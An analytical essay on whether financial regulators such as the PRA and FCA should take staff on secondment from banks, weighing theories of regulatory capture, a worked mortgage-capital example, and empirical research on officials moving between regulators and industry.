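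Baroness Bennett pointed out that she was one of the few speakers with no financial interest or past career in the sector to declare. She wanted broader perspectives on regulation than insiders could give. On that view, a regulator that borrows staff from banks should also borrow them from consumer groups, universities, or organisations such as Transparency International, which she cited on money laundering. They would know less about how a bank runs its models, but a lot about what happens to its customers or where dirty money goes.

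Supporters of secondments can reply that a regulator ignorant of banking is easy to mislead, and so can end up serving the industry even without secondees. This is a fair point, especially where the regulator has no staff of its own who can check what a firm tells it. The risk of borrowing staff therefore has to be weighed against other ways of getting the same knowledge, as well as against doing nothing.

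### Choosing between the alternatives

The PRA already uses most of the alternatives together. They differ in how quickly they work and in who ends up with the knowledge.

| Option | What the regulator gains | How long the gain lasts | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | More specialist applicants, fewer departures | While pay stays competitive | Higher levies and arguments over who gets the money |
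| Hiring from industry | Knowledge of the trade in everyday supervision | Until the person leaves or the knowledge dates | Old ties, and perhaps a later return to industry |
| Senior advisers | Experienced judgement on difficult decisions | The length of the appointment | Little contact with most front-line staff |
| Training | Basic competence across many teams | As long as the trained staff stay | Slow, and someone has to know enough to teach |
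| Inward secondment | Up-to-date knowledge, quickly | Often only the length of the loan | The secondee still works for the firm |

For work that a regulator does every year, hiring permanent staff, at higher pay where needed, seems better than borrowing them. The PRA will be reviewing banks' capital models for as long as banks use them. If it borrowed a new analyst each year, it would have to start again each time, and the person who knew most about the models would always have a job waiting at a bank. A permanent hire may also have old loyalties and may eventually return to industry, but can spend five or ten years getting better at the work and teaching others.

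Senior advisers are most useful for judging whether a plan makes sense as a whole. Someone who has run a bank may see quickly that a proposed merger is too ambitious. But they may not have worked on a credit model for twenty years, which would make them a poor choice to check one.

Secondments make most sense when the knowledge is new, fast-changing and scarce outside the industry. If banks adopted a new kind of payment system next year, the FCA might find nobody to hire who had run one and no course to send its staff on. Borrowing someone for six months from one of the banks that built it could be the fastest way to learn. The secondee could train a small team and help write the FCA's first questions for firms, while the FCA's own staff made the decisions about individual banks. The secondee would be less useful in this role than as a full member of a supervisory team, but the FCA would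 keep more of their knowledge after they left.

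## What regulatory capture is and how a secondee could bring it about

If the FCA borrowed someone from a bank and later wrote a rule that banks liked, its critics would probably call this regulatory capture. They could be right, but the rule could also be a good one that happened to suit banks, or an honest mistake. Scholars disagree about how much a critic has to show before using the term. This matters for secondments because a secondee could shift a decision without anyone planning it.

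### Does capture have to be deliberate?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, limits on new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. One of his examples came from the early 1930s, when American railways were losing business to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railways.

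Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article, although people now identify the idea with him. A fifty-year reassessment on ProMarket cites his famous sentence as the main example of his tendency to claim too much.

Another objection is to Stigler's method of inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains by it. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so finding that a group gained doesn't show that the regulation was meant to benefit it.

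*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, by the Harvard scholars Carpenter and Moss (2014), sets a much higher standard. It defines capture as an industry repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this standard, a critic should first give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong. The critic should then show that policy moved away from that interest towards the industry's, and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

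Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are more common. The standard requires intent on the part of the industry, but the official may be unaware of it. A sincere secondee could therefore bring about capture if a bank chose that person in order to weaken a rule. A secondee who favoured the bank on their own initiative is harder to classify, because they were employed by the bank while working for the regulator.

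Capture also comes in degrees. Under what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, industry influence makes regulation less useful, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. If a few secondees made a capital rule somewhat too lenient, that would be weak capture at most, since a lenient capital rule is usually better than none.

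### Influence without bribes or job offers

James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) describes how an industry can get its way when officials are neither corrupt nor persuaded by the evidence alone. Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group (identity), people they look up to (status) and people they know socially (relationships). A bank's lawyer may have all three advantages, having gone to the same law school as the official, earning several times as much, and sending their children to the same school as the official's.

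Most of Kwak's evidence comes from experiments and workplaces unrelated to regulation. In one study, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than those of other platoons, although the army had assigned officers to platoons at random. In another, players whom researchers labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, even though the labels were effectively random. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's productivity depended on the productivity of the colleagues immediately behind, who could watch the cashier work, but only if they often shared shifts.

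A decision on a bank's capital is very different from one made at a supermarket till, because it usually involves several people and written reasons. Some regulators have nevertheless recognised the problem in their own work. Kwak reports that Adair Turner, as chair of the FSA, used the phrase "cognitive capture" for regulators' tendency to solve problems together with a firm instead of enforcing the rules.

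Kwak acknowledges that his theory is hard to test. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, recalled that the hard part of the work was distinguishing cultural capture from ideology, meaning officials' own views about the world. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and that data on officials' social ties are hard to find. Carpenter and Moss would still require proof that firms deliberately shaped officials' outlook and that the public lost out. Kwak uses "capture" more loosely, for influence that can produce the same results as traditional capture.

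Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, drops the requirement of intent. American law obliges an agency to consider all comments it receives on a proposed rule. Firms with enough money can send letters, data and technical appendices, and threaten to sue, until smaller groups can no longer afford to keep up. The agency then hears mainly from one side. Wagner argues that this can distort the outcome even when officials are determined to resist capture and the firms are not trying to manipulate anyone.

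Wagner wrote mainly about American environmental rules, but her theory also has implications for secondments. A secondee who could tell a regulator which 20 pages of a 900-page submission mattered would reduce the burden that she thinks causes capture, but would also be deciding which 880 pages nobody else read.

The broader sense of capture seems more useful to a regulator deciding whether to borrow staff. If a secondee's advice leaves a bank with too little capital, the bank is equally unsafe whether or not the advice was sincere. Carpenter and Moss's standard is better for accusing a particular bank of wrongdoing.

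### Conflicts of interest, agreement and mistakes

A secondee from a bank has a conflict of interest from the first day because of their position, but capture occurs only when regulation itself becomes biased. A conflict may never affect a decision, and regulation can become biased even if none of the officials involved has a personal stake.

Capture can be hard to distinguish from honest agreement with industry. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over the late fees on her credit card. During the case, the regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, under which Citibank had to follow only the law of South Dakota, where its card business was based. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and ruled for Citibank. Kwak, who recounts the case, sees this as part of a long campaign to free national banks from state rules, but he accepts that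 a regulator could sincerely have thought that one set of rules would make credit cheaper, or could simply have read the statute that way.

In such a case, one can ask whether the regulator would have accepted the same argument from somebody else. If the regulator would have dismissed the Citibank rule had a consumer group proposed it with the same evidence, then the bank's identity probably influenced the decision. Nobody can rerun the decision to find out, but a regulator can ask itself the question before it decides.

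A regulator that misjudges risk through carelessness will sometimes demand too much capital and sometimes too little, so a long run of mistakes in the banks' favour is a stronger sign of capture than one large mistake. Even then, the regulator may have relied on a bad theory that was widely believed at the time. A sensible policy can also turn out badly by chance, so a bad result does not prove that the decision was bad.

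### A bank modeller on loan

Even a small change in judgement could matter, as an invented example shows. A bank lends one of its modellers to the PRA for a year to help review how lenders estimate the risk of their mortgages. The bank has £20 billion of mortgages and must have capital worth 11% of its risk-weighted assets. It calculates those assets by multiplying its loans by a risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier loans.

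If the average risk weight is 10%, the £20 billion of mortgages counts as £2 billion, and the bank needs 11% of that, or £220 million, in capital. If the average weight is 15%, the mortgages count as £3 billion and the bank needs £330 million. The difference is £110 million, or £22 million for each percentage point of risk weight.

The risk weight depends partly on how much the bank expects to lose when a borrower defaults in a recession. In the standard formula, the weight rises in proportion to that loss. If the bank expects to lose £30,000 instead of £20,000 on a defaulted loan of £200,000, the weight rises by half, for example from 10% to 15%.

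The PRA team has to decide which recession lenders should use for this estimate. The bank uses the one that followed the 2008 crisis. Some supervisors also want lenders to use the early 1990s, when more British borrowers lost their homes, which would produce a higher figure in this example. The bank can reasonably object that its records from the 1990s are poor and that mortgage lending has changed a great deal since then. But the next recession may look more like 1991 than 2009, as the supervisors can reasonably reply, so a competent modeller could honestly take either side.

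#### Selection by the bank

The modeller's influence begins with the bank's choice of whom to send. Say three of the bank's ten modellers have argued with their manager for years that the bank should use data from the 1990s. When the PRA asks for a secondee, the manager picks someone capable and pleasant who thinks the bank's model is sound. The manager may not be thinking about the bank's capital, since few managers would choose to be represented by a colleague who thinks their work is wrong. The PRA then gets a sincere advocate of the £220 million figure and never meets the three who disagree.

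The bank might also send whoever it can most easily spare. The PRA would then have a different problem, because it would be relying on a weak modeller.

#### Loyalty and career incentives

The modeller knows that a 15% weight would cost the home bank another £110 million of capital, and that the people who would have to find it will decide on the modeller's next promotion. Without deliberately deciding to help the bank, the modeller might check every step of the argument for using the 1990s but accept the argument against it after one reading. Kwak suggests that the influences he describes can make it easier for officials to adopt positions that suit their careers while still believing they are serving the public.

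These incentives can also favour strictness. If the modeller came from a lender that already used data from the 1990s, that lender would probably want its rivals to face the same high risk weights. The direction of any bias depends partly on which bank seconded the modeller.

#### Framing of technical questions

As the expert, the modeller will probably write the first draft of the options. The draft offers two, both based on data from the 2008 recession, one with a small safety margin and the other with a larger one. A footnote mentions the 1990s but describes the records from that period as unreliable. Senior staff choose the larger margin, which gives a risk weight of 11.5%, and feel that they have been strict. The bank needs £253 million of capital, which is £33 million more than it wanted to hold but £77 million less than it would have needed if senior staff had chosen to use data from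 the 1990s.

Other mortgage specialists on the team might well notice the missing option, but a team without any might be too embarrassed to ask about it. Kwak describes a similar difficulty before the 2008 crisis, when banks wanted to use statistical models to calculate their capital. Regulators who might not have understood the mathematics had to choose between old rules that everyone knew were crude and new methods that famous economists supported.

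Framing can also help the home bank by making rules stricter. If the modeller recommended allowing only lenders with thirty years of their own data to use their own models, this would sound prudent, but it would force newer lenders to use the regulator's fixed risk weights, which are usually higher. This is close to Stigler's argument that industries use regulation to limit competition, and a regulator that looked only for leniency would miss it.

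#### Ties with colleagues

After six months, the modeller has helped several colleagues with difficult files and eaten lunch with them most days. When the home bank submits its next model, the colleagues know someone who helped to build it and whom they consider competent and honest. They may read it less suspiciously than a model from a bank where they know nobody. Kwak's three influences could all be at work, since the modeller is now part of the group, knows more about the subject than the others, and is a friend.

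The modeller may also form ties to the regulator, start to think like a supervisor and return to the bank with less patience for its arguments. Kwak cites research suggesting that people belong to several groups at once and act as members of whichever group is most prominent to them at the time. With a PRA manager and a PRA pass, the modeller could easily identify with the regulator for most of the year.

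#### Access after return

Back at the bank, the modeller knows which arguments the PRA team found convincing and whom to ring with a question. In the bank's next application, the modeller answers the team's usual objections in advance. The modeller can do this without revealing anything confidential, using only a general sense of how the team thinks.

Large firms already have much better access to regulators than anyone else. Kwak quotes Gary Gensler, who chaired the American derivatives regulator, as saying in early 2011 that probably more than 90% of his agency's 475 meetings over the previous five months had been with larger institutions or corporations. A secondee who returned to a large firm would widen this gap.

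### What each channel would look like from outside

Each of these five channels should leave a different pattern that a regulator could look for in its own files, but each pattern also has an innocent explanation.

| Channel | What a regulator might see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the bank | Secondees agree with their bank from the first day, more than its other specialists do | People who like their employer's methods are keener to volunteer |
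| Loyalty and career incentives | Advice favours the home bank most when more money is at stake, and more so as the return date approaches | Secondees know those questions best and grow more confident |
| Framing of technical questions | Papers drafted by secondees contain fewer options, mostly ones the home bank already uses | A specialist has discarded options that would not work |
| Ties with colleagues | The secondee's team asks the home bank fewer questions than other teams do | The team now understands the bank's model |
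| Access after return | The home bank has more informal contact and gets faster approvals | It sends in better applications |

A better test than counting questions or approvals would be to compare banks' losses in a recession with what their models had predicted. If only the banks that had lent staff lost more than predicted, the regulator had probably been too easy on them. But a regulator might wait ten years for a recession, and the FCA would have too few secondees to learn much from the comparison.

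A small experiment would be quicker. The PRA could give a past mortgage file to two teams, only one of which included a secondee, and compare the options they considered and the risk weights they recommended. Repeating this with enough files would show something about how secondees affect framing, but very little about what happens after they return to their employers.

### Ignorance also breeds capture

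The mortgage example is unfair to secondees in one respect, because it compares the modeller's advice with a 15% risk weight that the PRA might not have reached alone. Without anyone who understood the models, the PRA might have accepted a 10% weight from every bank.

*Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, by Hakenes and Schnabel, presents a theoretical model of how capture could happen without bribes or friendships between regulators and bankers. In the model, banks look for arguments against tighter regulation, and a more sophisticated bank can more easily find one that the regulator does not understand. The regulator will not admit that it does not understand, because doing so would damage its reputation, so it approves weak banks that it should have treated more strictly.

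Complexity has a similar effect in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a theoretical paper about regulators that can hardly develop expertise of their own. The more complex the policy, the more the outcome favours the firm. Regulators in the paper learn about the industry by watching how firms regulate themselves. When a tough regulator wants something different from the firm, the firm puts less effort into regulating itself, for fear that the regulator will use the results against it.

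Keeping industry at a distance therefore has a drawback. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that industries produce useful information when they try to influence regulation, and that a regulator that shuts out the influence loses some of that information. A secondee is an unusually good source of it because colleagues can ask follow-up questions all day without worrying about looking uninformed in front of a bank's lawyers.

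The modeller could have the opposite effect from the one in the earlier example. Suppose a rival bank's loss estimates leave out the worst year after 2008, and only the modeller notices. If the rival also had £20 billion of mortgages and an 11% capital requirement, and correcting the estimates raised its risk weight from 10% to 15%, it would need an extra £110 million of capital. The modeller would have no reason to keep quiet about the omission, since the rival competes with the home bank.

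This is a good argument for having expertise, but it supports secondments less directly. Neither theoretical paper concludes that regulators should borrow staff from the firms they regulate. A regulator that knows nothing about mortgage models and borrows one modeller still depends on industry for its knowledge, and now much of it comes from a single bank. The PRA would benefit most if someone on its permanent staff knew enough to argue with the modeller, but regulators most want secondees in the areas where their own staff lack that knowledge.

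Other remedies for ignorance don't involve a home employer. OECD's *Revolving Doors* (2009), a draft paper on financial regulators, distinguished expertise from experience in the industry and suggested training regulators whose careers would not depend on the firms they regulate. Another article on ProMarket recommends simpler rules, because complexity makes regulators depend on industry for explanations. For example, if every mortgage had the same fixed risk weight, the modeller would have no model to defend.

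Simple rules are crude, though. International rules once treated all mortgages as half as risky as commercial loans, which Kwak says everyone knew was wrong. Under such a rule, a bank needs the same capital for a small loan on an expensive house as for a loan that covers almost the whole price, so it has a reason to make more of the riskier loans. As long as the PRA lets banks use their own models to avoid this problem, it will need people who can find faults in those models. For some models, the only people who can do that may still work for a bank.

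## Evidence from studies of staff who move between regulators and industry

The mortgage modeller in the example goes back to the bank after a year, but researchers have almost always studied people who moved between regulators and industry, in either direction, with no agreement to return. The findings seem to conflict. SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the SEC had been tougher than their colleagues, while American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them.

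These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. Studies of officials' general toughness have mostly found little harm from the revolving door, with one important exception, while studies of how officials treated a particular past or future employer have mostly found favouritism. The findings of favouritism are more relevant to secondees, because a secondee has a particular employer.

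### Two predictions about an official who may leave

Suppose a supervisor at the PRA hopes to work for a bank in three years. The supervisor might go easy on banks that could offer a job, or spend time making friends at them. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, call this the rent-seeking hypothesis. But banks also pay for people who understand the rules, so the supervisor might instead try to become known for finding problems that others miss. This is the human capital hypothesis, and it predicts tougher regulation.

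Thekind of supervisor a bank tries to hire depends on what it wants them to do. It will look for someone well liked if it wants them to call former colleagues on its behalf, or someone good at inspections if it wants help passing its next one.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a similar pair of hypotheses, which they call "quid pro quo" and "regulatory schooling". Under the schooling hypothesis, officials who will later earn money from knowing complicated rules have a reason to favour complicated rules and strict enforcement of them. So even if researchers find that departing officials were strict, the public may not have gained from it.

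The same supervisor could also be rigorous with nineteen banks and lenient with a twentieth, where a friend has mentioned a vacancy, and still have an excellent average record.

No study has everything needed to separate the hypotheses. A researcher would need to know what each official decided about each firm and where the official later worked. The researcher could then compare an official's treatment of the future employer with the same official's treatment of similar firms, and with other officials' treatment of that employer. Cases would need to be assigned at random, because otherwise officials might choose easy cases from firms they like. The researcher would also need a later check on whether each decision was right, and a record of the cases that officials decided not to pursue.

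Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) point out in *Closing the Revolving Door* that most studies identify movers only after they have moved. If a bank hires a supervisor who was always sympathetic to banks and never changed a decision to get the job, the data will still show a lenient official who was hired by a bank.

### Officials who were tough before they left

deHaan and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms, 11% left for other employers and the rest stayed. The researchers used three signs of toughness: how much money the SEC recovered, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

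Lawyers who left for law firms of any kind had results similar to the others', except that they obtained larger damages in cases that had any. The result was clearer for lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC. The researchers ranked the lawyers by how often their next employer had done so. A rise from the median to the 75th percentile of that ranking was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

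The best lawyers may both win more and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues reply that, if so, talented lawyers who left for other destinations should also have been tougher, and they weren't. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the specialist firms may be the best judges of who is good at SEC cases.

A few of their results suggest rent seeking. Among SEC lawyers who later joined specialist firms, those in Washington, close to the agency's senior officials, were less likely to have cases that led to criminal proceedings. Damages were lower when the defending law firms employed more former SEC lawyers, which suggests that some of the influence occurs after people leave the SEC. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC charged chief executives less often, but this difference disappeared when the researchers compared 15 lawyers' last-year cases with their own earlier cases.

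The study has two gaps that matter for secondments. It includes only cases in which the SEC had already decided to sue, and a lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour would probably try to stop the case much earlier. It also has no lawyers who joined a law firm they had litigated against, so it shows how tough the lawyers were in general but not how they treated a future employer.

Lucca and colleagues studied far more people but had less information about each. They collected the online CVs of about 34,000 current and former staff of American banking regulators and tracked their job changes from 1988 to 2013. They compared these moves with the number of severe enforcement orders, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, that each federal regulator issued in each state and year.

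Slightly more officials left for the private sector when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should have left if they were trading leniency for jobs. Many more people also joined regulators at such times, and the link between enforcement and arrivals was about six times as strong as that between enforcement and departures. The researchers read this as support for regulatory schooling, in which people join to learn the new rules and leave to profit from them, but they call their test "admittedly naïve".

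Their caution is justified, because the same pattern could appear even if nobody's career plans had affected a decision. When banks in a state get into trouble, the regulator issues more orders and hires more examiners, and the banks need people who know how to respond to the orders. The state totals would also hardly change if an examiner spared one bank and then joined it.

The CVs give better evidence on how long people stay. About 88% of those who became banking regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who started two decades later. The typical stay was six years, but people with postgraduate or law degrees stayed about two years less than others. American regulators, at least, do seem to struggle to keep their most qualified staff.

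### Officials who favoured a future employer

The best data come from outside finance, at the patent office. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. Many examiners later join such firms, where the pay is much higher. The office assigns applications within each specialist group more or less at random, so examiners cannot easily choose promising applications from a firm they favour.

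Examiners granted between 12.6% and 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would otherwise have granted 60 of a firm's applications would have granted about 68 to 71. The result held when the researchers compared the same examiner's decisions on different firms, so general leniency does not explain it.

The extra patents also received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents than others did, a common but rough sign of a less important invention. This makes it hard to argue that the examiners simply recognised good work from firms they admired.

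Several other patterns suggest that the examiners had jobs in mind. They were 6.2% to 11% more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer. People often look for work in places they know, and the examiners were also more generous to firms near the university they had attended, a preference not found among examiners who stayed at the patent office. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

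Tabakovic and Wollmann note that none of this requires a secret bargain, since an examiner who avoids annoying a possible employer would produce the same figures. They also accept that the hope of a good job may make examiners work harder overall, an effect their method cannot measure.

Patent examiners have unusual freedom, though. A supervisor has to review a junior examiner's decisions, but the review is mostly a formality. Many more people are involved in a PRA decision on a bank's capital model, so one person's wish to please a bank would probably change fewer outcomes.

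Credit rating analysts are closer to finance, although they work for private companies. They judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and some later join those borrowers. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but the researchers found no sign that they inflated anyone else's. Averaging all of an analyst's ratings would therefore have largely hidden this bias.

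Tabakovic and Wollmann estimated a small effect, about a tenth of the usual spread in ratings (0.1 standard deviations).

*The Job Rating Game* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2019) reports Elisabeth Kempf's study of analysts who rate complex debt. Analysts whose chance of a job at an investment bank was one standard deviation higher gave ratings that were 38% to 44% more accurate. Kempf also found evidence of capture. The prospect of a bank job apparently made analysts better at their work but made some of them more lenient toward the bank that would hire them. A rating agency that banned such moves might lose more accuracy than it gained.

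### Officials who came from industry

Secondees come from industry and then return to it, so studies of staff who join regulators from industry are at least as relevant as studies of staff who leave for it. In the best of these, which is also recent, Matthew Kubic, Sara Toynbee and Rui Silva studied the SEC accountants who check companies' published financial statements. Most used to work for one of the four largest accountancy firms, which audit most listed companies, so an accountant who came from Deloitte often checks figures that Deloitte approved.

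McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight* covers more than 19,000 reviews and more than 250 accountants, whose previous employers the researchers found through information requests. The researchers identified errors from financial statements that companies later had to correct. Review teams caught 32% of these errors when nobody on the team had worked for the company's auditor, and only 16% to 19% when somebody had.

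Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024), in *Conflicted Regulators*, put the reduction at about 30%, which is smaller than the gap between those rates, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. They found that teams with such a connection asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong, and when they did ask, were less likely to get the company to correct those parts.

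The accountants were checking a client of their old firm, not the firm itself. Toynbee stresses in *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* that they had no financial incentive and no continuing relationship with the firm, and she suspects that the bias is subconscious. The bias was strongest in an accountant's first three to five years at the SEC and then faded. It was also weaker in people who had held another job between the accountancy firm and the SEC.

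Another explanation is that people who learned accounting at the same firm share its blind spots. Someone who spent eight years at Deloitte may be so used to a Deloitte method that they don't think to question it. This effect would also fade with time. The distinction matters to a regulator choosing a remedy, because an accountant with a misplaced loyalty might respond to a reminder about impartiality, while one with a blind spot needs a colleague who trained somewhere else.

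The study covers only errors that were eventually corrected, so the true gap could be wider if connected teams also missed more of the errors that never were. The SEC also did not assign reviews at random, although only a fairly unusual pattern of assignments would halve the rate at which teams caught errors.

deHaan and colleagues also looked at lawyers who had come to the SEC from private practice and found no difference in how tough they were. Their sample was small: 195 combinations of a lawyer and a case, of which 141 involved someone from a law firm. More importantly, they tested whether these lawyers were softer on everyone. They did not test whether a lawyer was softer on the clients of a former firm, which is where Kubic and colleagues found the problem among accountants. A former industry employee can evidently be a perfectly good regulator of most firms and a poor one of a few.

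### What firms gain from hiring regulators

Firms' reasons for hiring former regulators offer indirect evidence about which hypothesis is right. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) studied executives at American financial firms who had worked for bodies such as the SEC and the Federal Reserve. The number of top executives per firm with this experience rose by 24% between 2001 and 2015. According to *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, the sample had 994 listed firms, and 31% of them had at least one such person on the board or in a senior post.

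*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* found that a firm's share price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced one of these appointments, and by 0.8% when the appointee was a board member or one of the top three executives. This is compatible with either hypothesis, because shareholders would welcome both a skilled risk manager and someone with useful connections.

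More tellingly, in the quarter after the appointment, measures of the firm's risk fell and it did more to manage risk, especially if the new executive came from a regulator that supervises firms' soundness. This supports the view that firms hire former regulators for their expertise rather than their influence. But firms choose when to hire, and one that had already decided to become more cautious might hire a former supervisor to help. In that case, the earlier decision would explain the fall in risk better than the new executive would.

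UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires by improving audit quality* describes research by Hendricks, Landsman and Peña-Romera on the PCAOB, the American audit regulator. They identified 104 people who had worked on inspections there and then taken senior posts at one of the 11 largest audit firms, and compared these moves with 2,361 inspections. Firms hired more former PCAOB staff after bad inspection results. Inspectors then found fewer faults in the period after the year the new staff arrived, but not in that year itself.

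The delay is what one would expect if the new staff had to change how the firm carried out audits. Some improvement was likely anyway, since a firm that has just had an unusually bad inspection will often do better next time by chance. A firm can also have fewer faults on record without doing better audits if it knows which files the inspectors will open. Former PCAOB staff at KPMG tipped off the firm about which audits the board planned to inspect. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) mentions this scandal alongside research that found benefits for audit quality.

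The PCAOB also hires many people from the firms it inspects. More than 40% of its employees in November 2019 appeared to have worked for one of the four largest audit firms, according to *How Accountants Took Washington’s Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Fewer recorded faults might therefore also reflect friendlier inspectors, even if nobody leaked anything.

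Some government agencies supply many more company directors and executives than others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises a study of all 6,430 directors and executive officers at the companies in the S&P 500 share index. The 495 who had come from government were spread across 298 of the 500 companies. The Federal Reserve had supplied 65 of them and the SEC 13. Only 128 of the 495 had moved to a company in the sector they used to work on. The study did not examine how these people behaved in office, so it shows where the opportunity for favouritism is greatest but not whether anyone took it.

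### What happens when rules make leaving harder

If the hope of an industry job makes officials lenient, officials who lose that hope should become tougher. Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested this with an American law that bars senior federal officials from contacting their old agency on someone else's behalf for one year after they leave. The ban applies to officials whose basic salary reaches a threshold, which was $172,400 in 2021. An official who wants to keep the option of lobbying can therefore avoid the ban by earning slightly less than the threshold.

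Many regulators apparently hold their pay down to stay under the threshold. The researchers examined pay records covering 22 million federal employees between 2004 and 2021 and found 33 agencies with a suspicious cluster of salaries just below it. They estimate that 49% of the regulators in those agencies held their pay down, at an average cost of $6,400 each. These regulators were often high performers who had been earning promotions and bonuses faster than their colleagues until they came close to the threshold.

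The SEC was exempt until 2013, and its salaries showed no significant cluster until then, so a quirk of government pay scales is unlikely to explain the pattern. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found the same behaviour in Congress, where staff kept their salaries just below the level at which a 2007 law would have stopped them from lobbying their former employers for a year.

After the SEC's exemption ended and the ban began to apply, SEC lawyers above the salary threshold, whose outside job prospects had worsened, increased their enforcement activity. Kalmenovitz and colleagues take this as evidence that the prospect of a private job had made them more lenient.

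This result is the exception to the generally reassuring findings on overall toughness, and it comes from the same agency that deHaan and colleagues studied. Both results could be right, because a lawyer who hopes to move to private practice might bring fewer cases but fight hard in those that reach court, where future employers are watching. The two studies also cover different years, and the lawyers above the threshold were by definition senior.

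Tighter rules would change little, if the researchers' economic model is correct. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5% and the number of people willing to work in government by 0.13%. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7% and recruitment by 0.2%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is plausible that the effects are small because officials can keep avoiding the ban by staying under the threshold.

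### The missing studies of secondees

No published study seems to have measured whether secondees treat their home organisations differently from other firms. The SEC's accounting fellows would be the obvious group to study first. No study appears to have examined how the SEC treated their old firms either.

POGO's *Captured* gives the example of Wes Bricker, who left PwC to become an SEC fellow, went back to PwC, returned to the SEC and became its chief accountant, and left in 2019 to be a vice chair of PwC. His career shows that a fellow can reasonably expect to be welcome back even after resigning from the firm, but it is not evidence that he favoured PwC.

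Toynbee cites a more troubling case, reported by the New York Times in 2021, in which tax lawyers from the largest accountancy firms joined the US Treasury, drafted tax rules that benefited their clients, and then returned to their old firms with promotions and higher pay. Formally, they changed jobs twice and were not on secondment, but they did almost exactly what critics fear a secondee would do. Still, reporters look for cases like this, and they would have had no reason to write about a tax lawyer who drafted an even-handed rule.

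Research is scarce partly because there are so few people to study. If the SEC had taken three fellows a year since 1972, it would have had about 160 by now, fewer than the accountants in the study of financial statement reviews. Those accountants also left a record of thousands of separate reviews, whereas fellows mostly give advice. The FCA has so few secondees at a time that it would need many years to build a useful sample, and it would have to record what each one worked on.

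A researcher with access to the chief accountant's consultation files might still be able to study the fellows, by checking whether the office accepted PwC's proposals more often while a fellow from PwC worked there. Fellows must stay out of their old firm's business, so any difference would probably have come through their colleagues.

### Which findings should carry over

Until someone studies secondees directly, a regulator has to rely on evidence about people who changed jobs. Three features of a secondment matter most when applying that evidence: everyone knows in advance where the secondee is going next, the stay is short, and the secondee usually has little formal power.

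| Finding about people who changed jobs | Expected effect in secondees | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing errors connected with an old employer | Stronger | The old employer is also the current one |
| Favouring the firm that will employ them next | Stronger motive, less power to act on it | The next employer is certain, but other people usually decide |
| Favouring other firms that might hire them | Weaker | They already have a job to go to |
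| Working harder to impress future employers | Weaker | They have less need to attract offers |
| Reducing risk at the firm they join | Weaker | Most return to less senior posts, with less experience of regulation |
| Reacting to limits on later jobs | Silent | A secondment assumes that the person will go back |
| Leaving regulators when the economy is strong | Silent | The agreement sets the end date |

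A secondment can weaken the incentive to work hard that the revolving door creates. Under the human capital hypothesis, an SEC lawyer has reason to work hard on a difficult case because winning it impresses potential employers. The mortgage modeller's next promotion depends on a manager at the bank, who may never find out how good the modeller's work at the PRA was and might dislike some of it. So a secondment may keep the drawback of the revolving door while losing part of its main benefit. A modeller who hoped to stay at the PRA, or to move to a different bank, would have more reason to do good work.

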